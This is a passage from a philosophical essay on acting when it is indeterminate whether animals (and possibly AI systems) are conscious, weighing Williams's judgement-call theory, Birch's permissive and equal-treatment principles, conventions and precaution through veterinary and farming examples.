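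Taken literally, this rule requires an agent to settle in advance what to do in every situation that might arise, since nobody knows which choices lie ahead. Williams calls someone who could do this a hyperplanner. He does not object to the rule as advice to hyperplanners, but he could no more adopt such a plan than hit a bullseye from twenty metres, and a theory of decision is supposed to help with the choice we face now.

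His solution is for the agent to keep a list of sharpenings, which at first includes all of them. When she does something that is wrong on some of them, she crosses those off, and every later act must be best on at least one that remains. By making the first exchange, the vet crosses off the sharpening on which "conscious" means N. On the one that remains, the second exchange would reduce 15 units to 5, so she has to refuse it.

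An agent who follows Randomize can use the same record. Williams considers two successive offers that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts both. In his example, 30 per cent of the sharpenings favour accepting only the first offer, 20 per cent favour accepting only the second, and 50 per cent favour accepting neither. The agent accepts the first offer with a chance of 0.3. If she accepts it, none of the remaining sharpenings favour the second, so she refuses it. If she refuses the first offer, two sevenths of the remaining sharpenings favour the second, so she accepts it with a chance of 2/7. Her overall chance of accepting only the second offer is therefore 0.7 × 2/7, or 0.2, which matches the share of sharpenings that favour doing so, and she never accepts both.

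Many choices leave the record unchanged and so do not bind anyone. Giving the dose to the pig when the pig and the hen are equally badly hurt is right on both sharpenings, so it rules out neither. A vet could do this for years and still be free to decide that hens are conscious when she finally meets a hen with the greater need. Tossing a coin also leaves the record unchanged, but because it favours neither sharpening over the other. If Alpha invests because of the toss, he has no ground for refusing the broker's refund, and he is still exposed to the loss. The difference between making up one's mind and tossing a coin therefore has practical effects when choices come in a series, though it looked slight in a single case.

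Adam Elga found a further problem with the choice-by-choice version when he commented on a draft of the paper. In his example, adapted to the vet, she can treat the hen now for 15 units, treat the pig now for 10, or wait five minutes and then choose. The drug will work slightly better after the wait, adding one unit whichever animal she treats. Waiting keeps both options open, so she should obviously wait. But she knows that she will then choose at random. If hens are conscious, waiting is worth the average of 15 and 10 plus one, which is 13.5, less than the 15 from treating the hen now. If they are not, waiting is worth 6, less than the 10 from treating the pig now. The rule forbids her to wait because an immediate treatment is better in either case.

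Williams replies that when we value waiting on a given sharpening, we should assume that the vet will later do what is right on that sharpening. Waiting is then worth 16 if hens are conscious and 11 if they are not, which makes it the best option on both sharpenings. He offers two ways to justify the assumption. One relies on the thinner kind of judgement call and treats the record only as a way to coordinate the vet's actions with a sensible plan. The other is mind making, in which the vet assumes that she acts rationally. Once she has treated the hen, she can infer that treating it was rational, and therefore that hens are conscious.

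That inference is hard to accept. If she had treated the pig, the same reasoning would have led her to the opposite belief, so it gives her no evidence about hens. Mind making may describe how people come to hold such beliefs, but it does not give them a reason to keep those beliefs.

The bookkeeping version avoids this difficulty but has another. Some rules require a person with a range of probabilities always to act on one particular value in that range. Lennertz (2022) asks in what sense that value is not simply her probability. The same question applies to a vet who must act for the rest of her career as though hens were conscious. On the mind-making version, the answer is easy because she now believes that they are conscious. On the bookkeeping version, she remains neutral only in what she says when no choice depends on her answer, such as when a student asks her whether there is a fact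 about hens' consciousness.

### Switching without a determinate loss

So far, the case for consistency rests on sequences that leave the agent worse off on every sharpening. The permissive principle forbids far more sequences than these. Suppose the vet faces the same hard choice twice, with different animals each time. She can give either a hen 15 units of relief or a pig 10.

| What the vet does | Value if "conscious" means F | Value if "conscious" means N |
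|---|---|---|
| Treats the hen both times | 30 | 0 |
| Treats the pig both times | 20 | 20 |
| Treats one hen and one pig | 25 | 10 |

Treating one hen and one pig is a change of mind, but it is not a value pump, because no available course of action is better on both sharpenings. It is better than treating two hens if hens are not conscious, and better than treating two pigs if hens are conscious. Williams's claim allows for this, since he says only that resolving the question one way and then the other "can" leave an agent determinately worse off.

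Williams's theory still forbids the mixed sequence of treating one hen and one pig over two days, because this compromise is not the best course on either sharpening. He accepts the same kind of result for single choices, writing that action under indeterminacy "does not tolerate compromise". His 2014 paper ends with a patient on the borderline between life and death, whom doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. If they were merely unsure whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible way to limit the possible waste. But if there is no fact about whether the patient is alive, the expensive treatment is best on one sharpening and no treatment is best on the other, so the theory rules out the cheap one.

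A neutral critic of the mixed sequence can truthfully say, without taking a view about hens, that the vet could have done better. But she cannot say what would have been better without taking a side, whereas in the case of the operating slots she could say that the vet should have kept the pig's slot. Her criticism of the mixed sequence therefore depends on the idea that it is always a fault to do what one knows is not best.

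That idea is false for ordinary uncertainty. In an example from Frank Jackson, a doctor must choose among three drugs. The first will partly relieve her patient's condition. Of the other two, one would cure the patient completely and the other would be fatal, but she cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, although she knows it is not the best of the three. Williams mentions cases like this as a reason to doubt that we should always choose the act most likely to be right. He treats indeterminacy differently because there are no probabilities with which to combine the two columns of a table. This explains why the vet cannot calculate that the compromise is best, but it gives no reason to think the compromise is wrong. Someone who finds it reasonable to share relief between the hens and the pigs has not made a mistake that a neutral critic can identify.

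The result also depends on there being only two sharpenings. If it is indeterminate how much the interests of non-conscious beings count, there may be a sharpening on which relief for a hen counts for exactly two thirds as much as relief for a pig. On that sharpening, all three courses in the table are worth 20, so the mixed sequence is tied for best and Williams's rule permits it.

Once there is a range of weights, the rule becomes the more plausible demand that at least one weight in the range fit all of the vet's choices. Suppose she must twice choose between a pig and a hen, and the pig needs 10 units of relief each time. She could treat a hen that needs 25 and later pass over a hen that needs 15, because both choices are right if a hen's relief counts for half as much as a pig's. She could not treat the hen that needs 15 and pass over the one that needs 25, since no single weight justifies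 both choices.

A neutral critic can object to that last pattern even if there are only two sharpenings. Treating the needier hen, and the pig on the other occasion, would have produced 35 units instead of 25 if hens are conscious, and the same 10 units if they are not. This suggests a weaker constraint than Williams's. An agent should avoid a course of action if another available one is at least as good on every sharpening and better on some. This constraint rules out value pumps, refusing both of Elga's bets, and favouring the less needy hen, but it allows the vet to treat one hen and one pig when their needs are the same each time.

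### Judging each choice at its own time

Even the weaker constraint depends on the assumption that we should assess series of choices. Williams admits that this assumption is substantive and that some decision theorists dispute it. Teddy Seidenfeld, for instance, holds that an agent who follows a certain rule for choosing under uncertainty will sometimes take a dominated path, but he does not count this against the rule.

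Sarah Moss makes a more general challenge by defending a time-slice view of action under indeterminacy, on which what a person ought to do now depends only on her present situation. Her past choices matter only through their present effects, such as what she now believes or which options remain. To see the view's appeal, suppose two vets have the same evidence, the same opinions and the same two injured animals to treat, but one of them made a judgement call about hens twenty years ago and has since forgotten it. It would be odd if that forgotten call meant she ought to treat one particular animal, while her colleague was free to treat either.

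Elga's objection to assessing the two bets together relies on the same idea, that a past refusal does not change what is now at stake. He infers that rational people never have imprecise probabilities. Moss argues in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015) that we should instead model decisions with imprecise probabilities on decisions in moral dilemmas. The standard example is Sartre's student, who must choose between caring for his mother and leaving to fight for his country. Suppose he decides to stay, spends a month at home, and then changes his mind and goes. He may have done less for the war than if he had left at once, and less for his mother than if he had stayed. People may regret the lost month, but few would say that his first decision meant he was no longer permitted to leave.

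The comparison does not make every combination of choices acceptable. As Lennertz describes Moss's proposal, an agent with an imprecise probability "identifies with" a precise one, which the imprecise probability does not determine. She acts well if she acts on the precise probability she identifies with at the time. A vet who still identifies with the view that hens are conscious acts wrongly, by her own current standard, if she passes over a hen with the greater need. If she has really come to identify with the opposite view, she does nothing wrong. Under this proposal, an earlier call binds the vet only while she still holds it.

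Defenders of the time-slice view also compare one person at different times to different people. If one vet gives up the pig's slot for the hen's, and a colleague on the next shift trades the hen's slot for the short one, the pig again gets 5 units instead of 10. The outcome is bad, but we would not ordinarily think the colleague was bound by the first vet's opinion about hens. They ask why a vet who works both shifts should be bound by her own earlier opinion.

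I think the best answer grants that the two vets in the example of the forgotten call should be free to do the same thing, but holds that we can assess more than single choices. Dividing her drugs among her patients over a week is an action of the vet's, just as giving an injection is, and an injection takes time too. She can foresee the whole week's work and controls it in a way that she doesn't control a colleague's. If by Friday her patients have received less relief than they could have had, whatever hens are like, she has failed in something she did, even if she didn't go wrong at any particular moment.

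How much this answer achieves depends on what the agent could foresee. Elga's bettor knows that both bets are coming. If she intends to refuse both, she has a bad plan at a single time, and a defender of the time-slice view can criticise it without appealing to the past. The vet with the operating slots may have had no warning of the second offer. By the time it arrives, the pig's original slot has gone and she cannot recover the 10 units. She has to choose between 15 or nothing and a certain 5, and a vet who had never made the first exchange could face the same choice. The second exchange is hard to fault by itself, but we can criticise her for having no settled practice, since a vet should expect offers of this kind even if she cannot predict any particular one. This criticism is stronger against a ministry that sets rules for farms every year than against someone who will face the question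 twice in her life.

### What releases an agent from a call

The permissive principle requires consistency with an earlier judgement call only while the agent's other relevant views stay the same. A new opinion on whether hens are conscious doesn't count as a change in those other views. If it did, agents could abandon any earlier call just by changing their minds about it, and the constraint would have no content.

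New evidence about hens can change how a vet should treat them without changing her earlier judgement call. If she judges that hens are conscious, she has in effect judged that "conscious" refers to F and accepted the scientific opinion that hens have F. If she then reads convincing research showing that they lack F, she should stop treating them as conscious. She has not gone back on her call, because hens are now non-conscious on both sharpenings. Research on human consciousness could have the same effect. Suppose she had assumed that F was entry to a global workspace, but scientists settled on a rival candidate from *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, such as becoming the object of a higher-order thought. She would have to reconsider whether hens have F, but she would still be applying the same call.

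Evidence would release the vet from the call itself only if it showed whether "conscious" refers to F or to N. Nicholas Shea's proposal about successful inferences seems to offer a way to find out. For example, people usually remember what they consciously perceived and rarely remember what they perceived unconsciously, so we could ask whether F or N explains this. Birch replies that both do, because N is the mechanism that carries out F in human beings, and so any explanation in terms of F has a complementary one in terms of N. Inferences about insects or robots, which have no N, could separate the two, but we could count those inferences as successful only if we had already assumed that "conscious" refers to F. If he is right, no discovery about hens will show the vet that she made the wrong call. She could still escape it by giving up the theory of mind that created the problem, for instance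 if she became a dualist and concluded that there was a fact about hens after all.

A change in moral outlook can make a judgement call unnecessary without showing that it was mistaken. If a pig's need is 10 and the consciousness multiplier is 6, a hen whose need is 15 falls in the range where the vet has to make a judgement call. If the vet comes to think that consciousness matters much less and lowers the multiplier to 1.2, the range shrinks to between 10 and 12. The hen should then get the dose whether or not it is conscious, and the vet can treat it without contradicting herself even if she sided with the pigs before. A change of view on an unrelated moral question, such as whether vets may lie to owners, should not have this effect.

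Regret alone does not free someone from an earlier judgement call. The vet who treated the hen may lie awake thinking about the pig, but she could have predicted that before she chose. Arbitrary calls with high stakes produce regret whichever way they go, so if regret were enough to cancel them, none would last. Regret may still lead her to notice that she is troubled by how much the pig was suffering, and to decide that severe pain should have more weight than she had given it. That new view would permit her to choose differently, even if she had felt no regret.

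The hardest question is whether the agent may simply make the call afresh. Williams gives no procedure for restoring a sharpening once she has crossed it off her record, though he does not say how long she should keep the record. Experience with vague words suggests that people do revise their arbitrary verdicts. In a "forced march", someone looks at a series of colour patches that runs from red to orange in steps too small to see, and must say whether each one is red. People feel strong pressure to repeat their last answer, and Williams's theory explains this well. If there are 99 borderline patches and 100 equally weighted places to draw the line, then someone who has called the first 90 patches red has a nine in ten chance of calling the next one red too. But when people finally switch, they often go back and withdraw "red" from the last few patches. Williams concedes that it is not obvious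 how to fit this into a model designed to keep later verdicts in line with earlier ones.

The pattern is a reasonable guide to what changing a judgement call should involve. People who switch stop treating the old answer as correct, even for the old patches. In the same way, a vet who sincerely decides that hens are not conscious has to accept that she was wrong to pass over the pig last month. If she will not accept that, she has probably not changed her mind and is only making an exception for the pig in front of her.

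Letting a vet remake the call as often as she liked would undo the theory. Over many hard choices between 15 units for a hen and 10 for a pig, a vet who decided afresh each time would achieve an average of 12.5 if hens are conscious and 5 if they are not. She would achieve the same by tossing a coin for every patient, which Williams's rule forbids. But the weaker constraint permits a single change of mind in a long career, as long as it does not waste what the earlier call achieved. Suppose a minister bans cages for laying hens and farmers spend heavily on new barns. If her ministry reverses the ban before any hen has left its cage, families have paid for the barns through the price of eggs and no hen has benefited, which is worse than never having imposed the ban, whether or not hens are conscious. If it reverses the ban after ten years, many hens have lived outside cages, and only someone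 who assumes that they felt nothing can say that the money was wasted.

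## What one judgement call implies for birds, octopuses, insects and robots

Suppose the vet who treated the hen now has one dose of painkiller for a pig and an octopus, and the octopus's injury is slightly worse. If all she decided last time was that hens are conscious, that decision doesn't help her choose, because someone can consistently believe that hens are conscious and octopuses are not. If judgement calls were about one species at a time, the demand for consistency would stop her from reversing her decision about hens but leave her free to decide either way about every other animal.

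The call constrains more than this only if it is about what "consciousness" refers to, which is how Birch describes it. An agent who has to decide about a bird associates consciousness with F, the functional property, and must then keep to that association when she meets a clever invertebrate or a robot. Her earlier call and the facts about octopuses together determine what she should do about an octopus.

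Even this constrains the vet only if some candidate properties are ruled out. Conscious human states all have N, the neuronal mechanism, so they also have the contrived property of "having N, or having F and belonging to a bird". A vet who took "consciousness" to refer to that property could treat hens and neglect octopuses without inconsistency. Birch's own candidates are kinds that would be useful to a science of the mind, which would not single out birds in this way. The permissive principle needs to be restricted to such kinds, although its wording doesn't include that restriction.

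### How closely a workspace must resemble ours

That restriction still leaves more than one functional candidate. If consciousness depends on a global workspace, a creature may need only a workspace of some kind, or it may need one with the particular architecture of ours. Birch points out that these two properties always occur together in humans, just as F and N do. He adds that Henry Shevlin has discussed a related idea called the "specificity problem". A very detailed description of the human workspace would exclude every other animal, and a very loose one might include systems that nobody believes are conscious.

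Carruthers thinks this problem of grain is the main source of indeterminacy. He argues in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that information in human beings either reaches the threshold for broadcasting or doesn't. The problem arises when we compare species, because the human workspace serves systems for report, reflective thought and thought about one's own mind, and other animals have simple forms of some of these systems and lack others. In *The problem of animal consciousness*, Carruthers (2018) imagines that we know everything about how a chicken, a salmon and a honey bee work, and argues that calling one of them conscious would add only a label. He also doubts that animal minds can be placed on a single scale from less to more like ours.

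In *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness*, Birch replies that Carruthers applies a double standard. Carruthers holds that no scientific discovery could show that consciousness comes in degrees, yet he expects science to overturn the equally ordinary belief that there is always a fact about whether a being is conscious. Birch also thinks researchers may yet link consciousness to a core broadcasting mechanism that a wide range of animals determinately share.

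In his 2022 paper, Birch suggests how one might find the right grain. He thinks Shea's appeal to successful inferences cannot separate F from N, but might separate two functional candidates. The right candidate would have just enough architectural detail to explain, for example, why people can usually remember and imagine the kinds of thing they have consciously perceived.

The result depends on which inferences we include. To explain the link with memory, we may need only a workspace connected to a memory system, which a hen could have. But we can also reliably infer that people who consciously see something can tell us about it, and explaining this requires mentioning language. If that inference counts, the concept may refer to something that hens lack. Shea's proposal therefore settles the grain only if there is a reason to favour some inferences over others.

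At the finest grain, even other people become doubtful cases. Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, objects that Carruthers's argument would leave no fact about human consciousness either. Carruthers accepts part of this, since in reply to readers of his posts he applied his conclusion to infants and to some adults with brain damage. A permissive principle on that basis would let an agent treat a brain-damaged patient as non-conscious as long as the agent did so consistently, and few people would accept that.

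### Three candidates and five kinds of being

A less extreme version of the problem needs three candidates: N, a coarse-grained workspace and a fine-grained workspace. A coarse-grained workspace is any arrangement that selects a small part of a system's information and makes it available for many different uses. A fine-grained workspace does this in roughly the human way. Information enters it suddenly, and either fully or not at all, and its activity can sustain itself without new input. In the table, a question mark shows that an entry is a guess about a matter of fact.

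| Being | Has N? | Has a fine-grained workspace? | Has a coarse-grained workspace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? |
| Hen | No | Yes? | Yes? |
| Octopus | No | No? | Yes? |
| Bee | No | No? | Yes? |
| Robot run by a language model | No | No? | Yes? |

A question mark means that we don't know the answer, though research could provide it. Disagreement among the entries in a row indicates indeterminacy, which would remain even if research replaced every question mark with an answer.

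When the vet treats a hen instead of a pig with a slightly smaller need, she rules out N. Both kinds of workspace remain, so she has not yet taken a position on octopuses, bees or robots. If she later chooses an octopus over a pig, she rules out the fine-grained workspace, and from then on she must treat bees and robots as conscious too. If she chooses the pig, she rules out the coarse-grained workspace and must treat bees and robots as non-conscious.

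The order in which a vet meets these cases affects how much freedom she keeps. If her first hard choice is between a robot and a pig and she favours the robot, she settles every row. If she favours the pig, she rules out only the coarse-grained workspace and may still decide either way about hens.

She also needs probabilities, because she doesn't know which entries are right. Suppose she has settled on the coarse-grained workspace and, as a hedonic utilitarian, gives no value to non-conscious relief. The dose would give the pig 10 units of relief, or the octopus 20 if it is conscious. If she thinks it 60 per cent likely that octopuses have a coarse-grained workspace, the octopus's expected relief is 12 units, so it should get the dose. At 40 per cent, its expected relief is 8 units, so the pig should get the dose. She can therefore treat a hen rather than an octopus with the same need without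 going back on her call, if she is more confident that hens have the workspace.

### What the evidence shows about animals and language models

Much of the evidence about animals doesn't address whether information about an injury enters a workspace of either kind. This includes Crook's octopus experiments and the similar studies of fish, birds and crabs that Birch cites.

The evidence about primates is more direct. In the discussion under *The Positive Semantic Argument*, Carruthers cites a 2012 study by Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, who showed monkeys a different image in each eye, so that the image the monkeys perceived kept changing. Some cells in the prefrontal cortex that respond to faces were active only while the monkeys perceived the face, even though the monkeys were making no response. Carruthers counts this only as evidence that the information was available for use. Such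 evidence supports the workspace entries for mammals.

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes trace conditioning, a test that would suit hens and octopuses. An animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. It can learn this without conscious access if the two overlap in time, but if a gap of a second or two separates them, workspace theory predicts that the animal must keep the first stimulus active in its workspace until the other arrives. If an octopus learned across the gap, we would have some reason to think it has a coarse-grained workspace, but we would need other tests for the fine-grained one.

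*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence about machines. The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, which also published the work. The model processes text through a series of layers. For each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the researchers measured how a small change in a layer's activity would alter the model's tendency to produce that word, then or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gave them a set of patterns for the concepts that the model is ready to put into words.

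They then tested whether these patterns play other roles that theorists assign to a workspace. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and named the franc as the country's old currency, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the strongest patterns altogether, the model could still write fluently but struggled with reasoning that took several internal steps.

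Gurnee and colleagues conclude that language models have something that works in many ways like conscious access in humans. They take no position on how this relates to subjective experience. They also don't claim to have found the whole architecture that workspace theory describes, since the model has no obviously separate input processors and broadcasts information in a single forward pass, without feedback loops. They note that their results have no bearing on theories that tie consciousness to a biological substrate. Their evidence therefore supports a "Yes" for language models under the coarse-grained workspace and does not change the column for N.

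Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, wrote their commentary at Anthropic's invitation. They think the model has many ingredients of conscious processing, but they also list differences. Sudden entry to its workspace "remains to be fully demonstrated", although later analyses showed the model switching abruptly to one reading of ambiguous evidence. It has almost no activity that continues on its own, no body that could produce signals of pleasure or pain, and no lasting memory of particular conversations.

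A description of the fine-grained workspace could include or omit any of these differences. Dehaene and Naccache suggest, for instance, that a series of layers might perform the function of the brain's feedback loops. Whether the model then qualifies depends on whether consciousness requires processing in several steps or activity that sustains itself, and further study of the model won't settle that. They also consider the details of how brains implement a workspace "largely irrelevant" to whether machines can achieve conscious processing. If type-B materialism is true, their view assumes that "consciousness" refers to a functional property and not to N, though there is no fact about which of the two it refers to.

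The higher priority principle applies only to beings that have interests, so for robots, unlike octopuses, we must also ask whether they have any. An octopus avoids places where it was hurt, but a workspace by itself doesn't show that anything is good or bad for a language model. A vet who is committed to the coarse-grained workspace could therefore still give a pig priority over a robot.

### How much depends on one call

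Birch objects to the permissive principle because of scale. The vet made the judgement call over a dose of painkiller, but the same call may go on to govern choices about fish farms, insect farms and future machines, where far more is at stake.

The same rule looks harmless when indeterminacy is mild. Suppose again that consciousness requires a layered cortex, and that one surviving species is on the border. An agent who treats that species as conscious commits herself only to treating other animals with at least as much layering as conscious too. Apart from the few on the border, she already treated these animals as conscious. Her call is as arbitrary as the vet's, but it affects hardly any other cases.

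The number of candidates affects how much depends on the vet's call. Suppose the guesses in the table are right and she faces two hard choices. She can first give 10 units of relief to a pig or 15 to a hen, and later give 10 to a pig or 15 to an octopus.

| What the vet does | Value if "conscious" means N | Value if it means a fine-grained workspace | Value if it means a coarse-grained workspace |
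|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the pig both times | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Treats the hen, then the pig | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Treats the hen, then the octopus | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Treats the pig, then the octopus | 10 | 10 | 25 |

If N and the coarse-grained workspace were the only candidates, Williams's rule would let her treat the pig both times or neither time. With the fine-grained workspace as a third candidate, she may also treat the hen and then pass over the octopus, because that is best if "conscious" refers to a fine-grained workspace. She must avoid only passing over the hen and then treating the octopus. A neutral critic can object to that sequence because treating the hen and then the pig is at least as good on every candidate and better on one.

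More candidates would loosen the constraint further, especially if Carruthers is right that resemblances between minds don't form a single scale. Suppose one candidate requires self-sustaining activity and another requires the ability to report. A hen might meet only the first requirement, and a language model only the second. The vet could then consistently decide in favour of hens and against robots, or the reverse. With enough candidates of this kind, she would be close to making a separate call for each kind of being. Birch's objection is therefore strongest if, as he optimistically assumes, science will settle on a single F.

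Even then, the objection does not show that the permissive principle allows anything determinately wrong. Someone who takes no view on whether hens are conscious has no more grounds to criticise a decision about a billion of them than a decision about one. But being safe from that criticism is little comfort to a person whose arbitrary call has affected a billion animals. The scale gives her a strong reason to use safe options where she has them. It also counts against treating a call she made about one dose of painkiller as final when she later decides about an entire industry.

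### When two agents make opposite calls

The permissive principle requires an agent's choices to be consistent with "the same agent's other choices". If one farmer treats hens as conscious and her neighbour treats them as non-conscious, both may be acting permissibly, and how well a hen lives will depend on which farm it hatched on. Two legislatures may likewise pass opposite laws. It is less clear whether a legislature with a new majority is still the same agent.

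Two agents who make opposite judgement calls can together cause a loss that neither would cause alone. Suppose one country bans cages and its farmers spend heavily on new barns. Shoppers then switch to cheaper eggs from a neighbouring country that allows cages, and the new barns close. As many hens as before live in cages, and the money spent on the barns is lost. This is worse than if neither country had acted, whether or not hens are conscious. A neutral critic could object if one agent had done all of this, but the permissive principle provides no objection when two agents do it between them.

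A shared convention might prevent such losses. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, argues that conventions can sometimes remove moral indeterminacy. His main example is a neighbourhood with no rule about noisy parties. Noise is clearly permissible at 8 p.m. and clearly impermissible at 3 a.m., but there is no fact about whether a party may go on until 11.30. If the residents unanimously agree to allow noise until midnight, the 11.30 party becomes determinately permissible, because each of them has given up any claim against it. They also become obliged to stop at midnight. Dougherty thinks a custom can have the same effect without an explicit agreement, if everyone comes to accept midnight as the customary limit and everyone knows this. The indeterminacy remains if the neighbours merely put up with the parties while half resenting them.

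That half-resentment also matters for the permissive principle. Dougherty tentatively compares it to the attitude of someone who suspects, but doesn't know, that a neighbour has run over her pet. He thinks this attitude can be appropriate toward an act when there is no fact about whether the act was permissible. If so, an onlooker who takes no side on hens may still half-resent the vet, and Williams's claim that the vet escapes neutral sanction is too strong.

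Dougherty puts several limits on what conventions can do. A convention settles matters only within the community that accepts it, so two countries could have opposite conventions about hens. An unjust convention may settle nothing, and people who openly reject a convention keep their claims unless they accept that the majority should decide. The most important limit for animals is that a convention can make an act permissible only when the indeterminacy comes from the claims of people who can waive them. Dougherty's example is a foetus on the borderline of being a person. The moral reasons against abortion then come from the foetus, so a community cannot make abortion determinately permissible by waiving its own claims. It can only impose obligations on itself, such as a duty not to end such pregnancies, and that would take a valuable freedom away from women.

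The same limit applies to hens. No agreement among farmers and shoppers can make it determinately permissible to treat hens as non-conscious, because people can't waive claims that hens may have. But people can bind themselves to treat hens as conscious, and where only people would be made worse off, they can remove the main objection to doing so. If families who would pay more for eggs freely accept a ban on cages, the ban wrongs none of them even if hens feel nothing, though poorer families who refuse would still have claims against it. In the vet's case, the pig would be made worse off and can't agree to anything, so a convention that favoured hens would not remove the pig's claim.

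A community also could not settle whether hens are conscious by agreeing on a definition of "conscious". On Carruthers's account, people apply the concept of consciousness to their own experience without following any public rule. A new definition would therefore change how they use the word but leave open whether hens have the kind of state that each person picks out in her own case.

Robots could complicate Dougherty's limit, because a robot run by a language model might be able to say that it waives its claims. Its agreement would count only if it were the kind of being that has claims, and if it is indeterminately conscious, there may be no fact about that. Dougherty says that members of an oppressed group do not usually waive their claims when they accept the norms that oppress them, and the same doubt would apply to a robot if its makers had trained it to agree.

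## The equal-treatment principle: act as if the animal were conscious

Under the permissive principle, two countries with the same evidence about hens can pass opposite laws, each based on an arbitrary decision. The equal-treatment principle, Birch's Blocking principle 2, removes the need for that decision. Wherever an indeterminately conscious animal might suffer, an agent must treat it in all respects as if it were conscious. The vet therefore gives her one dose to the hen, because its injury is slightly worse than the pig's. Her colleague on the next shift would do the same, and so would she in twenty years, so nobody needs a separate rule about consistency. She has to act as if the hen were conscious, but she doesn't have to believe that it is.

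The condition about suffering limits the principle. An animal can suffer only if it is conscious, so there is no fact about whether the hen can suffer either. The condition therefore has to cover any state that would be suffering if "conscious" referred to F, the functional property. It then covers an octopus injected with acid, but not a robot that has a workspace and no good or bad states. The condition also leaves out pleasure. A farmer might be able to give either the pig some straw to root in or the hen some sand to bathe in, when neither animal will suffer without it. The principle doesn't apply to that choice, even though there is still no fact about whether the hen is conscious. The permissive principle does cover such choices.

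The principle must also bind people who could relieve suffering they did not cause, such as the vet, because Birch tests it on someone who could rescue an animal from torture. His wording is less clear, since he describes the relevant contexts as those in which the animal "may be caused suffering", which could mean that the principle binds only people who inflict suffering.

### Precaution about uncertain sentience

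Birch (2017) defended a similar rule for animals whose consciousness is merely unknown. He argued for treating an animal as conscious wherever widespread practices would cause it extreme suffering if it were conscious. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch 2024) illustrates the danger of the opposite policy with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. Hospital staff presumed she was unconscious, so they didn't explain her breathing tube or her feeding tube. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening the suction through her mouth had been and how she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

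The book is about sentience, by which Birch means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. He argues that treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing tends to do it terrible harm, whereas taking precautions for a being that feels nothing may waste time and money, a harm that is often less serious and easier to control. The minister deciding whether to ban cages for laying hens seems to face the same imbalance. Cages may cause suffering on an enormous scale if "conscious" refers to F, while a ban mostly costs money if it refers to N, the neuronal mechanism.

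*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2026) reviews Birch's book and Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle*. Sebo distinguishes two ways of taking possible harms seriously. The expected weight view multiplies a harm by its probability. The precautionary view tells us to act as if a harm will occur whenever it might. The expected weight view is enough to justify giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, because the expected loss is 10. Giving up 10 units to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 500 requires a stronger principle, because the expected loss is only 5. The equal-treatment principle resembles the precautionary view, since it counts the hen's pain in full.

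The reviewers object that precaution does not determine which mistake to avoid. A government that most wants to spare fish will restrict fishing on weak evidence that fish feel pain. One that most wants to protect the people who catch and eat them will wait for stronger evidence and can also claim to be cautious.

This objection is most serious when another animal would suffer because of the precaution. In the earlier example, treating the pig was worth 10 units in any case, while treating the hen was worth 12 if the hen was conscious and 2 if it was not. Treating the pig therefore loses 2 units if "conscious" refers to F, and treating the hen loses 8 if it refers to N. A vet who wants to avoid the worst outcome will treat the pig, and so will a vet who gives the two sharpenings equal weight, because treating the hen is then worth 7 on average. But the equal-treatment principle requires her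 to treat the hen. Birch's point about unequal mistakes supports the principle when the precaution makes eggs more expensive, but not when it leaves a pig in pain.

The number of insects, which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put at about 10<sup>19</sup>, adds to the difficulty. If each could feel a millionth as much as an average person, insects together would have over a thousand times as much at stake as humanity. Someone who thinks it only 10 per cent likely that insects are conscious can divide the insects' stake by ten. The equal-treatment principle allows this kind of reduction for doubt about whether insects have F, but not for the indeterminacy of "conscious". The two reviewers disagree about how to respond to such calculations. One is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, and the other would rather change any principle that implies this.

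### Reasoning about vagueness as if it were uncertainty

Precaution was designed for cases where we do not know the answer, so its defenders must show that it also suits cases where there is no answer. *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning* (Dunaway 2017) outlines a way to do this for vague moral questions. Dunaway argues that nobody can avoid such questions, and that an attractive response is to maximise expected moral value. This gives a definite answer about what to do, but the answer depends on which theory of vagueness is true.

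An example from Williams shows that the best choice can depend on the theory of borderline cases. A bower bird, which loves blue things, can create either one blue object or two borderline blue ones. Suppose an object adds a unit of value only to the extent that it is true that it is blue. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, the two borderline objects add nothing, so the bird should create the blue one. If borderline claims are both true and false, a view Williams associates with Dominic Hyde and Graham Priest, the two objects add two units. If truth comes in degrees, the two objects add 1.2 units if each is blue to degree 0.6, but only 0.8 if each is blue to degree 0.4.

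The same theories would give different advice about the hen. If it is neither true nor false that the hen is conscious, its interests get no extra priority. If it is true to some degree, they get a fraction of the extra priority. They get as much extra priority as the pig's interests only if it is both true and false that the hen is conscious. Dunaway's approach may therefore give a definite decision without supporting equal treatment.

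Williams objects that someone who knows there is no fact has nothing left to investigate. This objection applies to any attempt to treat indeterminacy as uncertainty. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, explains normative indeterminacy in terms of resistance to inquiry. The objection matters for precaution because ordinary precautions are provisional. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch wants decisions revisited whenever significant new evidence emerges, and he lists spiders and insect larvae among the priorities for research. Precautions for hens could end if research showed that hens lack F, but if hens have F, the precautions will be permanent, because no experiment can settle what "conscious" refers to.

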